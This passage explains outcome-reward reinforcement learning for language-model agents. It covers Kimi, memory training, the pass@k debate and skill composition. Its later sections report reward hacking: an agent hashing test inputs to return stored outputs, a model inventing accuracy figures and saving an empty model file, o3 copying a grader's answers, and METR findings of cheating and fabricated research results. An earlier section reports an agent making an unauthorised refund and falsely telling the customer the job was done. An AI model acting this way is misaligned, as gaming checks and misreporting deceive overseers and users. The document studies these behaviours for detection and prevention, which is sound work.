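where $R(\tau)$ is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 otherwise, $L$ is the turn at which the penalty starts, and $T_{\max}$ is the turn limit. Suppose the penalty starts at turn 30 and the limit is 40. A correct patch at turn 35 earns 0.5, and one at turn 40 earns 0, the same as a wrong patch at turn 10. A wrong patch at turn 40 earns −1. This discourages an agent from wandering until its turns run out. But if all ten attempts at a hard task fail, the shortest failures still get a positive advantage, and the agent learns to give up sooner on a task it has never solved.

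### Rewarding shorter searches

*Kimi-Researcher* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a research agent that searches the web, reads pages and runs code. The agent takes 23 steps and explores more than 200 web addresses per task on average. Its pass@1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many academic fields, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, which the company attributes almost entirely to reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI reported these figures itself, and OpenAI's o3-mini judged the answers.

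Moonshot AI designed some of the training questions so that an agent could not answer them, or could do so only very inefficiently, without a particular tool. This made tool use pay off even though the reward was for the answer. The training algorithm was mainly REINFORCE, with a discount for correct episodes. If a correct episode has $T$ steps and an outcome reward of $r$, step $i$ receives

$$r \times \gamma^{\,T-i}$$

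where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. The last step gets the full reward, and each earlier step gets a little less than the one after it. Take $\gamma = 0.95$ as an example. In a search that succeeds after 10 steps, the first query gets $0.95^9$, or about 0.63. In one that succeeds after 40 steps, it gets $0.95^{39}$, or about 0.14. If two opening queries both eventually lead to the right answer, training reinforces the one with the shorter route more than four times as strongly. A quick wrong answer gains nothing, because the discount applies only to correct episodes.

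The discount is a disadvantage when a question really does need a long search, because the opening query of a 50-step episode gets a reward of only 0.08, however good it was. Long searches also require a way to manage the agent's context, the text it can read at once, which web pages could otherwise fill in fewer than 10 steps. Moonshot AI added a mechanism that keeps important information and discards documents the agent no longer needs, which allowed episodes of more than 50 steps. In an early comparison, a model trained with this mechanism took 30% more steps and scored higher.

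### Learning to keep notes

An agent can also learn to manage its own memory. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, gave agents an ordinary folder that persists when their context is cleared, and rewarded them for completing the task. They trained a single agent in four environments:

- In Shop, the agent makes six purchases in a row, and an earlier purchase or customer preference determines the right choice later. One wrong purchase ends the episode.
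- In Coding, it repairs a software repository within 40 steps, and hidden tests check the patch.
- In DeepResearch, it searches a fixed collection of documents, and a language model judges the final answer.
- In AutoResearch, it builds a machine-learning model from a supplied dataset, and a private grader scores the predictions.

When the context is nearly full, or a shopping session ends, the environment prompts the agent to write a file of up to 8,192 bytes describing the current state of the task. The environment then clears the conversation and supplies the task instructions and the file's name, but not its contents. The agent has to open the file to continue where it left off. It can also write other notes at any time.

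This experiment used PPO with a critic, the second model that GRPO leaves out. After each response, the critic estimates the reward still to come. That estimate is used to compute the response's advantage, which all its tokens share. A useful note at turn 12 can therefore receive a different advantage from a useless command at turn 13. The critic adds no reward, and its estimates help only as far as they distinguish useful notes from useless ones.

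Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, for 12,800 episodes and called the result CAMG-RL. For comparison, they trained the same model with two other kinds of memory. CompactionRL learns to compress its context into a summary, and AgeMem has six special-purpose memory tools. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Shop | Coding | DeepResearch | AutoResearch | Average |
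|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model with the folder | 11.6 | 10.9 | 36.7 | 10.2 | 17.4 |
| AgeMem | 16.7 | 26.6 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 25.3 |
| CompactionRL | 97.5 | 19.5 | 50.8 | 24.2 | 48.0 |
| CAMG-RL | 97.1 | 26.6 | 55.5 | 38.3 | 54.4 |

Shop accounts for much of the overall improvement. Excluding Shop, the average rises from 19.3% to 40.1%, compared with 31.5% for CompactionRL. Adding existing memory software to the untrained model barely helped, with averages of 19.7% for Mem0 and 17.8% for Letta Code. The agent therefore had to learn what to store and when to look at it.

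To test whether the notes mattered, Luo and colleagues erased the trained agent's files the first time its context was cleared. Average success fell by 14.1 points. Substituting notes from a different task reduced it by 11.5 points. When they retrained the model without updating on its memory-related responses, success reached only 21.1%, close to the starting model's rate. An agent trained with the required file as its only memory reached 41.8%, so the additional notes were useful too.

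The environment prompts the agent to write the required file, so writing it does not show that the agent has learned to take notes. Luo and colleagues therefore counted episodes in which the agent voluntarily stored something, retrieved it and used it. The share of such episodes rose from 8.0% in the first quarter of training to 20.9% in the last.

AgeMem never completed such a sequence in training, and it tried its memory tools in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo and colleagues measured the probability of each kind of memory action before reinforcement learning and found that the model favoured ordinary file commands over the special tools, probably because its pretraining text contained many examples of people working with files. As with backtracking in the Countdown experiments, the model hardly ever tried the behaviour, so reinforcement learning had few attempts to learn from.

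The improvement carried over to existing benchmarks. CAMG-RL scored 15.8% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 7.6%, and a version with 9 billion parameters scored 27.6%, up from 14.8%. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of only 22 machine-learning competitions, the smaller model rose from 0% to 4.5% and the larger from 4.5% to 9.1%, so each gained one medal.

### Checking records instead of replies

A final check is harder to design for customer service because an agent may tell a customer it has done something when it hasn't. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a Microsoft test system that ignores such claims and checks the records the agent leaves behind. The agent works in an isolated copy of a business's software, and a simulated customer answers its questions. Microsoft used the same check on records as the training reward.

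In one test, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, changed the booking anyway in 15 of 20 attempts, issued a refund and told the traveller everything was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left the booking and payments alone in all 20 attempts. The number of the benchmark's 507 tasks that it passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107.

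If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time on a task has a 12% chance of passing 20 times in a row ($0.9^{20}$). At 99%, the chance is 82%. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore greatly increase the number of tasks an agent always passes, even if it could already solve most of them sometimes. This matters to a business because one unauthorised refund in ten is too many. After training, the model still failed at least once on 400 of the 507 tasks.

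### Training at production scale

Large developers use the same kind of final check, but mix it with other signals. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model with 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. Training extended its context to 262,144 tokens. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated responses from earlier Kimi models and from in-house models specialised in particular fields. Reinforcement learning then used several rewards:

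- For reasoning and agent tasks with checkable results, a program scored the outcome.
- For open-ended tasks, language models acted as judges and scored qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot AI also applied these judges to coding and search agents, on top of the checked result.
- For visual tasks, the model could earn partial credit, for example for marking an object's position approximately.
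- An additional rule rewarded the model for using fewer tokens.

Models trained under a fixed token budget often kept their reasoning short even when they later had room for more, and so did worse on hard problems. To address this, Moonshot AI's token rule alternated between training at full length and training in which a correct answer earned its reward only if it stayed within a budget. The budget was based on the lengths of earlier correct answers to the same problem, and it applied only once the model's average accuracy on that problem was high enough. In a test on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, the rule reduced output by 25 to 30% with little loss of accuracy. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer.

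Kimi K2.5 can also divide a task among several copies of a model. A main agent, the orchestrator, creates subagents, gives each a part of the work and combines what they return. Training updates only the orchestrator's parameters and treats the subagents' reports like any other tool result. Moonshot AI chose this design because of credit assignment, since a subagent may have done its job badly even if the final answer is correct, or well even if it is wrong.

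The outcome alone did not reliably teach the orchestrator to delegate, because it tended to settle into doing everything itself. Moonshot AI therefore used this reward:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards the result of the whole task. The second term is meant to keep the orchestrator from collecting the first by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do. During training, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

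The limit on an episode's length also encourages useful delegation. When subagents work in parallel, only the slowest one counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\right)$$

$S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, usually one, and $S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number taken by subagent $i$. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 10, 12 and 40, the stage has 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator instead divides the same 62 steps of work into shares of 20, 21 and 21, the stage has only 22. Creating more subagents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest share.

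Both accuracy and the amount of parallel work increased during training. But the model was initially rewarded for working in parallel, so a final verdict alone might not have produced the increase in parallel work. On WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting many separate facts, the finished model scored 79.0% with subagents and 72.7% without, and subagents made such searches up to 4.5 times faster. This comparison measures the benefit of running subagents but not how much reinforcement learning contributed to it.

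*Kimi K2.5* reports a score of 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, almost twice that of the Nebius agent. But the model is much larger and had far more training of every kind, so the gap is weak evidence about the value of outcome rewards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the training mixtures behind GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored between 76.2% and 80.9% on the same benchmark. Outsiders cannot tell how much imitation preceded reinforcement learning in these models, whether judges scored intermediate steps, or how long the training episodes were. Their scores therefore cannot establish how much final verdicts contributed to their training.

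## Does the training create new abilities or sharpen ones the model already had?

Base models sometimes check and reconsider their work before any reinforcement learning, so training on outcomes alone might make good attempts more frequent without letting the model solve anything new. To test this, researchers give the base model more attempts. If it solves as many problems in 256 attempts as the trained model does, training has only made existing solutions more likely. If the trained model still solves more, it has probably gained new abilities.

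The number of attempts has to be realistic. A language model gives almost every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually write a correct solution by accident.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 at the same time. Suppose a test has ten problems, and training changes the chance of solving each one in a single attempt:

| | Before training | After training |
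|---|---|---|
| Six easier problems | 30% each | 80% each |
| Three harder problems | 2% each | 0.01% each |
| One impossible problem | 0% | 0% |
| **pass@1** | 18.6% | 48.0% |
| **pass@8** | 61.0% | 60.0% |
| **pass@256** | 89.8% | 60.8% |

The trained model is the better choice when each problem gets one attempt. But the untrained model overtakes it at eight attempts, and with 256 it solves about nine problems, compared with six for the trained model. Perhaps the three harder problems need a geometric argument that the model rarely produces, and training has taught it to use algebra everywhere.

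### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, together with versions that *SimpleRL-Zoo* had trained with GRPO. The reward was for correct answers only, with no format reward and no imitation stage. For each problem, Yue and colleagues sampled $n$ attempts, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include a success:

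$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Each model had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark. The trained models led with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on all six mathematics benchmarks, typically at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, but the starting models in those tests had already had instruction training.

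Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores, in per cent, were:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

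Most of the test gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 hardly changed. After that, pass@1 kept rising steeply on the training problems but barely on the test problems, and pass@256 fell on both. With 128 problems per step, the run went through its training set about 29 times, so some of the later drop in pass@256 may come from repeating a small set. The finding that training did not expand the range of problems the model could solve is better supported, since five other algorithms, including PPO, left pass@256 on the test problems between 67.0% and 69.7%.

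Lower entropy explains part of the loss in pass@k. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's sampling more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Sampling 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8 helped, but the base model still had a higher pass@k at large k.

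The results on individual problems are similar. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and failed on four that its starting model had solved.

The test can also detect a gain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and its pass@k stayed well above its base model's at every k measured. Imitating a stronger model let it produce solutions that the base model didn't produce in the same number of attempts.

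Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, looked for the same distinction in the parameters. They trained models on Countdown and, every ten steps, kept only the strongest direction of change in each parameter matrix (its "rank-1 component"). The training reward was well below that of ordinary GRPO, but test accuracy was only slightly lower. Ye and colleagues take this as evidence that training mainly makes sampling more efficient. This evidence is weak because a simple change to the parameters could still make a previously unsolvable problem solvable.

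### Could the extra successes be lucky guesses?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess uniformly, but a base model given many attempts may still reach some correct answers through bad reasoning.

Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30, and the curves looked much the same. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, those with an average accuracy below 5%. The base model had answered seven of these and, leaving out one ambiguous case, had at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model had a valid chain for four of its six.

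These numbers are small, and judging whether a chain is correct is harder than it sounds. One of the two base-model responses that Yue and colleagues present as correct answers a problem about 900 residents who each own at most four kinds of item. The response sets up the right formula but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel when it subtracts the second sum from the first, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73.

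Programming is a better check than mathematics because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a guess. The base models caught up there too. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites more favourable results for reinforcement learning when the metric assesses the reasoning as well as the answer. Lucky guesses may therefore inflate the base models' scores in mathematics, but they probably don't explain the whole pattern.

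Another reply, made in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), is that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that longer, carefully controlled runs can do this. The 450-step run suggests the opposite, but it reused the same 2,000 problems, so it is weak evidence about long training on more varied ones.

### Learning to combine known skills

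Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that if a base model can already solve most of a benchmark in 256 attempts, training on similar problems puts little pressure on it to learn anything new. They therefore designed a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeated letters, so it turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". If a second function then reverses the string, the answer is "saehit".

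Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned each function separately by imitating its own correct solutions. It wrote those solutions with the function's definition in the prompt, but the training prompts left the definition out. Reinforcement learning then gave a reward of 1 for the correct output string and 0 otherwise. Some versions trained on single functions and others on pairs. The test used functions the model had not seen during reinforcement learning, nested up to eight deep.

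Training on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two functions and near zero on combinations of three. If combining functions required only getting each one right, accuracy would have been 81% on two and 73% on three. Training on pairs raised accuracy on three functions from about 5% to 30%, and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on chains that long. A model trained to imitate correct solutions to the same pairs never got above 2.6% on three functions.

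The pass@k curves depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up with the trained one as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with five functions, a model trained on a mixture of single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points at pass@1 and about 25 at pass@1024. Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain that lead, because the answer is an exact string.

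Training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. On problems with three functions, more than half of the starting model's failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by analysing only one function. After training on pairs, these errors disappeared, and most of the remaining ones were mistakes in applying a single function. The skill also carried over to Countdown. A model that had learned basic Countdown arithmetic by imitation improved from about 17% to 35% on three-number puzzles after reinforcement learning on strings alone, while a model without that arithmetic failed completely.

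Other experiments suggest that this depends on what the model has practised. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned by imitation to solve short algebra problems, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them. It improved substantially if the imitation examples had included chains of two, and did not improve otherwise. Yuan and colleagues may have got a different result because their model started reinforcement learning on pairs, which it could sometimes solve. A model that starts on chains of three or more without ever having combined problems may get no successes to learn from.

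In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate skills and found that they rarely solved problems that required two skills together. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained on combined problems, made by joining two problems so that the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4% after this training and 40.3% after training on the original problems. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the starting model would have caught up with more attempts.

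Combining skills may also be easier in code, where a program can include two parts side by side. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on six separate skills for writing programs that simulate moving objects, and the model could then combine them. But its score stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *OMEGA* found the same for mathematics problems that call for a new strategy. So the evidence for new abilities mostly shows models combining existing skills in new ways.

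### Help with problems beyond the model's reach

Ordinary GRPO can't learn from a problem that the model never solves. Cai and colleagues tried to make such problems solvable. They sampled 256 attempts at each training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the model needed for its first success. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 problems, ten that usually took the model a little over 32 attempts and ten just beyond what it could solve in 256. The model imitated these solutions, then continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Cai and colleagues repeated the procedure three times.

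Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely by model. It lowered the average pass@256 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points and raised that of Qwen3-8B by 14. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 12.2% to 36.7%, compared with 33.3% for the curriculum. The base model's advantage at large $k$ is therefore less general than the earlier results suggested.

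Some of the figures are hard to trust. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that DeepSeek distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. A response limit or an unsuitable answer format may have lowered the small model's score, in which case part of any gain comes from recovering an ability it already had. Some counts of unsolved problems also don't match the percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but Cai and colleagues count 86.

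Even if the gain is real, outcome rewards did not produce it alone, because Cai and colleagues' method also uses 20 teacher solutions per round. These could account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model raises the whole pass@k curve. Cai and colleagues compare their full method only with the starting model and ordinary reinforcement learning, so their results don't show how much the teacher solutions contributed.

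### Does a long episode change the answer?

Yue and colleagues tested tasks without tools or feedback, and suggested that agents might gain more from training because they meet new situations as they act. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared trained agents with their base models and found that the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The tasks included a grid-navigation game and programming over several turns. The result held for GRPO, PPO, and GiGPO, an algorithm that derives finer-grained credit from the outcome reward.

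Simple arithmetic may explain why agents differ. Suppose every step of a task must succeed, and training raises the success rate of each step from 80% to 99%:

| Dependent steps | Before: one attempt | Before: 256 attempts | After: one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | almost 100% | 95% |
| 50 | 0.0014% | 0.4% | 61% |

The improvement per step is the same in both rows. With 5 steps, training seems to sharpen an existing ability, because the untrained agent succeeds within a few attempts. With 50 steps, the untrained agent succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so in practice the trained agent can do something new, even though the untrained agent could already do each step four times out of five. Whether training created an ability therefore depends on whether one counts steps or whole tasks.

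The argument assumes that one failed step ruins the episode. If the agent notices each failure and can retry the step once, its success rate per step rises from 80% to 96%, and it completes 13% of 50-step episodes even before training. With 256 attempts it would almost certainly succeed at least once, so training would again be sharpening an ability the model already had. Long episodes therefore change the answer mainly when mistakes are hard to notice or undo, such as a refund that has already gone out.

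The string model was 90% accurate on single functions but still couldn't chain them, so reliable steps are not always enough. An agent's task is easier in one way, because its tools return the result of each step, while the string model had to work out and keep track of every intermediate result itself.

The same arithmetic limits training. At one success in 70,000 attempts, only about one in 2,200 groups of 32 attempts would contain a success, so an agent could hardly learn the 50-step task from pass/fail results alone. It would first have to make the steps more reliable on shorter tasks, or get help from partial credit or examples. The string experiments show that practice on short chains can carry over to somewhat longer ones, but that was from two functions to five, far fewer than fifty steps.

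More attempts also help little if they all follow the same plan. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, regard exploration as a central obstacle for agents that rarely receive a reward. Their method, developed at Apple, uses a model's ability to plan in words so that it explores different strategies rather than different individual actions. Without this method, an agent looking for a lost invoice might make eight attempts that all search the same mailbox with slightly different keywords. If the attempts start from different plans, one of them may check the accounting software instead, and even a single success there gives GRPO something to reinforce.

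## Which unwanted strategies does a final check reinforce?

If only one attempt in a group passes the final check, GRPO reinforces that attempt, even if the agent cheated. Every token of a passing attempt gets the same positive advantage, whether the agent fixed the bug, exploited a gap in the tests, ran the same search five times or deleted a file that no test checks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies the verifier without doing the task as intended.

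In *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, an agent had to write a C compiler. Instead, it wrote a program that recognised the public test inputs by their hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) and returned stored outputs. This program passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the held-out ones.

Suppose a training run rewards an agent for passing the visible tests. The agent special-cases the test inputs in 2% of its attempts, and those attempts pass 90% of the time, while its honest attempts pass 5% of the time. The overall pass rate is 6.7%, and most of the passes come from honest attempts. But the average advantage, before division by the standard deviation, is +0.83 for special-casing and −0.02 for honest attempts. Training therefore moves the model toward special-casing, even though it started out rare.

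Longer tasks increase the shortcut's advantage over honest work. If each step of honest work succeeds 95% of the time and the task needs every step, the agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks but only 8% of 50-step tasks. A shortcut that takes two such steps works 90% of the time at either length. Longer episodes also tend to involve more files and tools, any of which may provide a way around the task.

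Training can leave in place actions that don't help. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that successful episodes contain redundant or even harmful actions, which get positive credit because the agent later recovered. On average, though, a harmless but unnecessary action gets zero credit, so training neither encourages nor removes it. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a score at the end of each episode and penalties for two kinds of misconduct. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two passages, 9.6% of the agent's actions exactly repeated an earlier one.

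The same holds for side effects that the verifier does not check, unless they help the agent pass. An agent that deletes someone's old backups to free disk space may finish more often than one that runs out of space. The deletion then receives positive credit on average.

### Measured rates

Published rates of reward hacking depend on the tasks, what counts as a hack and how evaluators look for it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives figures for OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

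| Source | Models and tasks | What counted as a hack | Detection | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks | Exploiting the scoring code or subverting the task's set-up | Another model flagged runs and people reviewed them | 0.7% of runs |
| METR | o3 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks | The same | People inspected unusually high scores, then every run of the affected tasks | 30.4% of runs (39 of 128) |
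| Thaman | 13 models on data, programming and log-analysis tasks | Any of six kinds of exploit, such as reading leaked answers or editing the checker | Fixed rules applied to logs of commands and file access | 0% to 13.9% of runs |

METR suggests that o3 hacked RE-Bench so much more often because it could read the entire scoring function there, though those tasks were also harder and used different agent software. Both of METR's detection methods miss cases. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both methods found the same two hacks, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found another. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem for exploits planted in its tasks, whose use a program can reliably detect, but an agent may find other exploits.

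Newer models also cheat at substantial rates on long tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software, but published no percentage. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, quoted by R&D World, that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

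METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers neither figure robust. A training run that accepted cheating attempts as successes would reward them in full.

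METR notes that models receive no reward during these evaluations, so hacking there is only indirect evidence of what training taught them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their scorer worked. This is also only indirect evidence about training.

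Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models comes closer to isolating the effect of training. On the same tasks with the same tools, DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. The two share a base model, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained on example answers and human preferences, which may have discouraged shortcuts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero lacked that training, so its reinforcement learning may explain only part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.5, which Thaman describes as combining reinforcement learning with broader safety training, had a hacking rate of 0%.

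Some of Thaman's smaller numbers are doubtful. Each family of tasks has ten instances of six steps, so a single hack would be 1.7% of the steps, yet DeepSeek-V3's rate is between 0.4% and 0.8% in every family. The difference between the two models is large enough to remain despite this problem.

Thaman also made the tasks harder while leaving the available exploits unchanged. The median number of tool calls in successful honest attempts rose from 12 to 23. All 13 models then hacked more often. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is consistent with shortcuts being more useful when honest work takes longer, although the harder versions also had tighter time and memory limits. In a separate test with chains of tasks, hacking rose sharply when the chain reached five tasks. The fifth task was also the first whose result the agent couldn't check,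 so length alone may not explain the rise.

### Verifiers that check too little

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) illustrates a weak verifier with a small digit task. A model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. The prompt contains a hint that has the correct last pair but an error in an earlier one. Copying the hint earns the same reward as working out the whole answer.

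In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to train a model and report the model's accuracy. The checker confirmed only that the report contained numbers in the right places and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checker's code, invented plausible numbers and saved an empty model file.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that training against a weak verifier teaches such behaviour. The weak verifier scored answers to medical and scientific questions against a list of criteria, and a stronger reference checked the scores. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria on which the model had just started to get credit. The share of this new credit that was undeserved rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The measure excludes anything the model already got credit for, so its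 earlier habits can't explain the rise. Medical training runs with models of three sizes showed the same pattern. However, the reward was a score over many criteria, so the percentages don't indicate how often a model would exploit unit tests.

Wrong verdicts also make a model less capable. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels during training, their search agent's success rate fell from 36.8% to 30.2% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts.

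### Tasks with no honest way to pass

A broken test or a missing file can make a training task impossible to solve legitimately, so only a hack can pass. If one attempt in a group passes by hacking the test, it alone gets a positive advantage, and training therefore reinforces only the hack. An underspecified task has a similar effect if its tests check for something the instructions never mention.

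Evidence on this cause comes mostly from evaluations. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found far more hacking on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, but it included only 9 ambiguous problems and 145 clear ones. It tested finished models, so it can show when they hack but not which stage of training caused the hacking. Models can hack even when the task isn't impossible. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes models exploiting the evaluation on realistic problems of making code run faster.

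Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of o3's behaviour. METR added various instructions to one RE-Bench task, including instructions not to cheat, and ran o3 20 times with each. The instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. On another task, o3 planned to copy the answer the scorer had already computed. METR then asked it ten times whether the user intended this, and it answered "no" every time. METR thinks reinforcement learning is a likely source of the habit, but can't confirm this because it has no access to o3's training. It also believes that a task's wording can affect how often models cheat, so rates from different prompts aren't directly comparable.

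### Rewards that ignore how the agent got there

An agent can also produce a correct result in an unacceptable way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finds the developers' original fix and copies it. The patch is correct and passes any fair test, but the agent hasn't debugged anything. In one of Thaman's log-analysis tasks, o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers in two tool calls, while doing the task honestly takes about eight. The answers were correct, so the run counted as a success, and only the log of file accesses revealed the shortcut. Because a final check doesn't assess how a model reached its answer, the model's written reasoning can also become disconnected from that answer.

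Search agents often reach a right answer without the right evidence. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Meng and colleagues' agent answered 70.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and identified all the supporting passages for only 51.8%. A reward for the answer alone would have given full credit for the remaining 18.7%. Reviewers checked a sample of these answers and found that 15% had a valid chain of evidence that the benchmark doesn't list.

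Meng and colleagues also tested whether changing the training signal changes the behaviour. They trained the same starting model in four ways, with or without separate credit for each decision and with or without penalties for unsupported claims and for attempts to read the grader's data. To estimate a decision's credit, they returned to that point in the episode, tried an alternative and compared the final scores. The results on MuSiQue, in per cent, were:

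| Training | Correct answer with complete evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 30.1 | 17.3 |
| With credit for decisions | 36.2 | 14.1 |
| With penalties | 31.0 | 9.6 |
| With both | 36.8 | 6.3 |

All four versions had the same pretraining and tools, so the differences come from the training signal. Even the "final score only" version had to supply the right evidence to earn its reward, so an agent rewarded for answers alone might make more unsupported claims.

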